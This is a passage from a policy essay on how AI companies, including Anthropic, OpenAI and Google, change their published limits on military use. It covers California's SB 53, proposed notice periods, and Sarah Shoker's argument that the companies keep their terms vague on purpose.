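| Anthropic's unilateral safety commitments | The board, after consulting the trust | A public record of changes, damage to its reputation | Made partly conditional in February 2026 |

In every case the company could change its own limit, and the cases differ mainly in when it faced that choice. Anthropic had to decide on its red lines during a public dispute, when changing them would have looked like surrender. The other changes came when no particular customer was publicly demanding them, and each company could present its decision as an ordinary update. A published limit may therefore be more likely to hold during a crisis than in the quiet months before one.

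The law does little to stop a company from weakening its own limits. Under SB 53, California can penalize a company for breaking its published safety framework, but the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. A company that wanted firmer limits could require six months' notice before weakening one, so that it could not drop a limit to win a contract already under discussion. None of the companies is publicly known to have such a notice period for limits on military use. The company could also let directors who have no part in sales decide whether to weaken a limit, much as Boulding and colleagues brought in a new decision-maker.

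Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, has a more sceptical explanation for why companies change their limits so easily. In The Decoder's summary of her argument, none of the leading AI companies has a coherent policy on military use, and they keep their terms vague on purpose so that their leaders stay free to decide. OpenAI banned all military use when she joined in 2021. By 2024, in her view, it had softened the ban with deliberately vague wording.

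Shoker included Anthropic in her criticism, pointing out that Amodei's statement of 26 February left room for fully autonomous weapons once the technology was reliable. She also argued that Anthropic's demands were close to existing US rules, since a Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. On that view, the Pentagon objected less to the limits themselves than to the precedent of letting a supplier set them.

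Her account fits the record at Google and OpenAI well, but vague wording also has an innocent explanation. Nobody can list every future use of a general-purpose model, and customers can work around a narrow ban. A company can keep a broad principle and add a few concrete cases that it will refuse whatever else changes. With the customs agency, it could refuse any contract that lets officers detain someone on the model's recommendation alone. The agency's lawyers and the company's employees could then check a draft contract against the policy without asking the chief executive what the policy meant.
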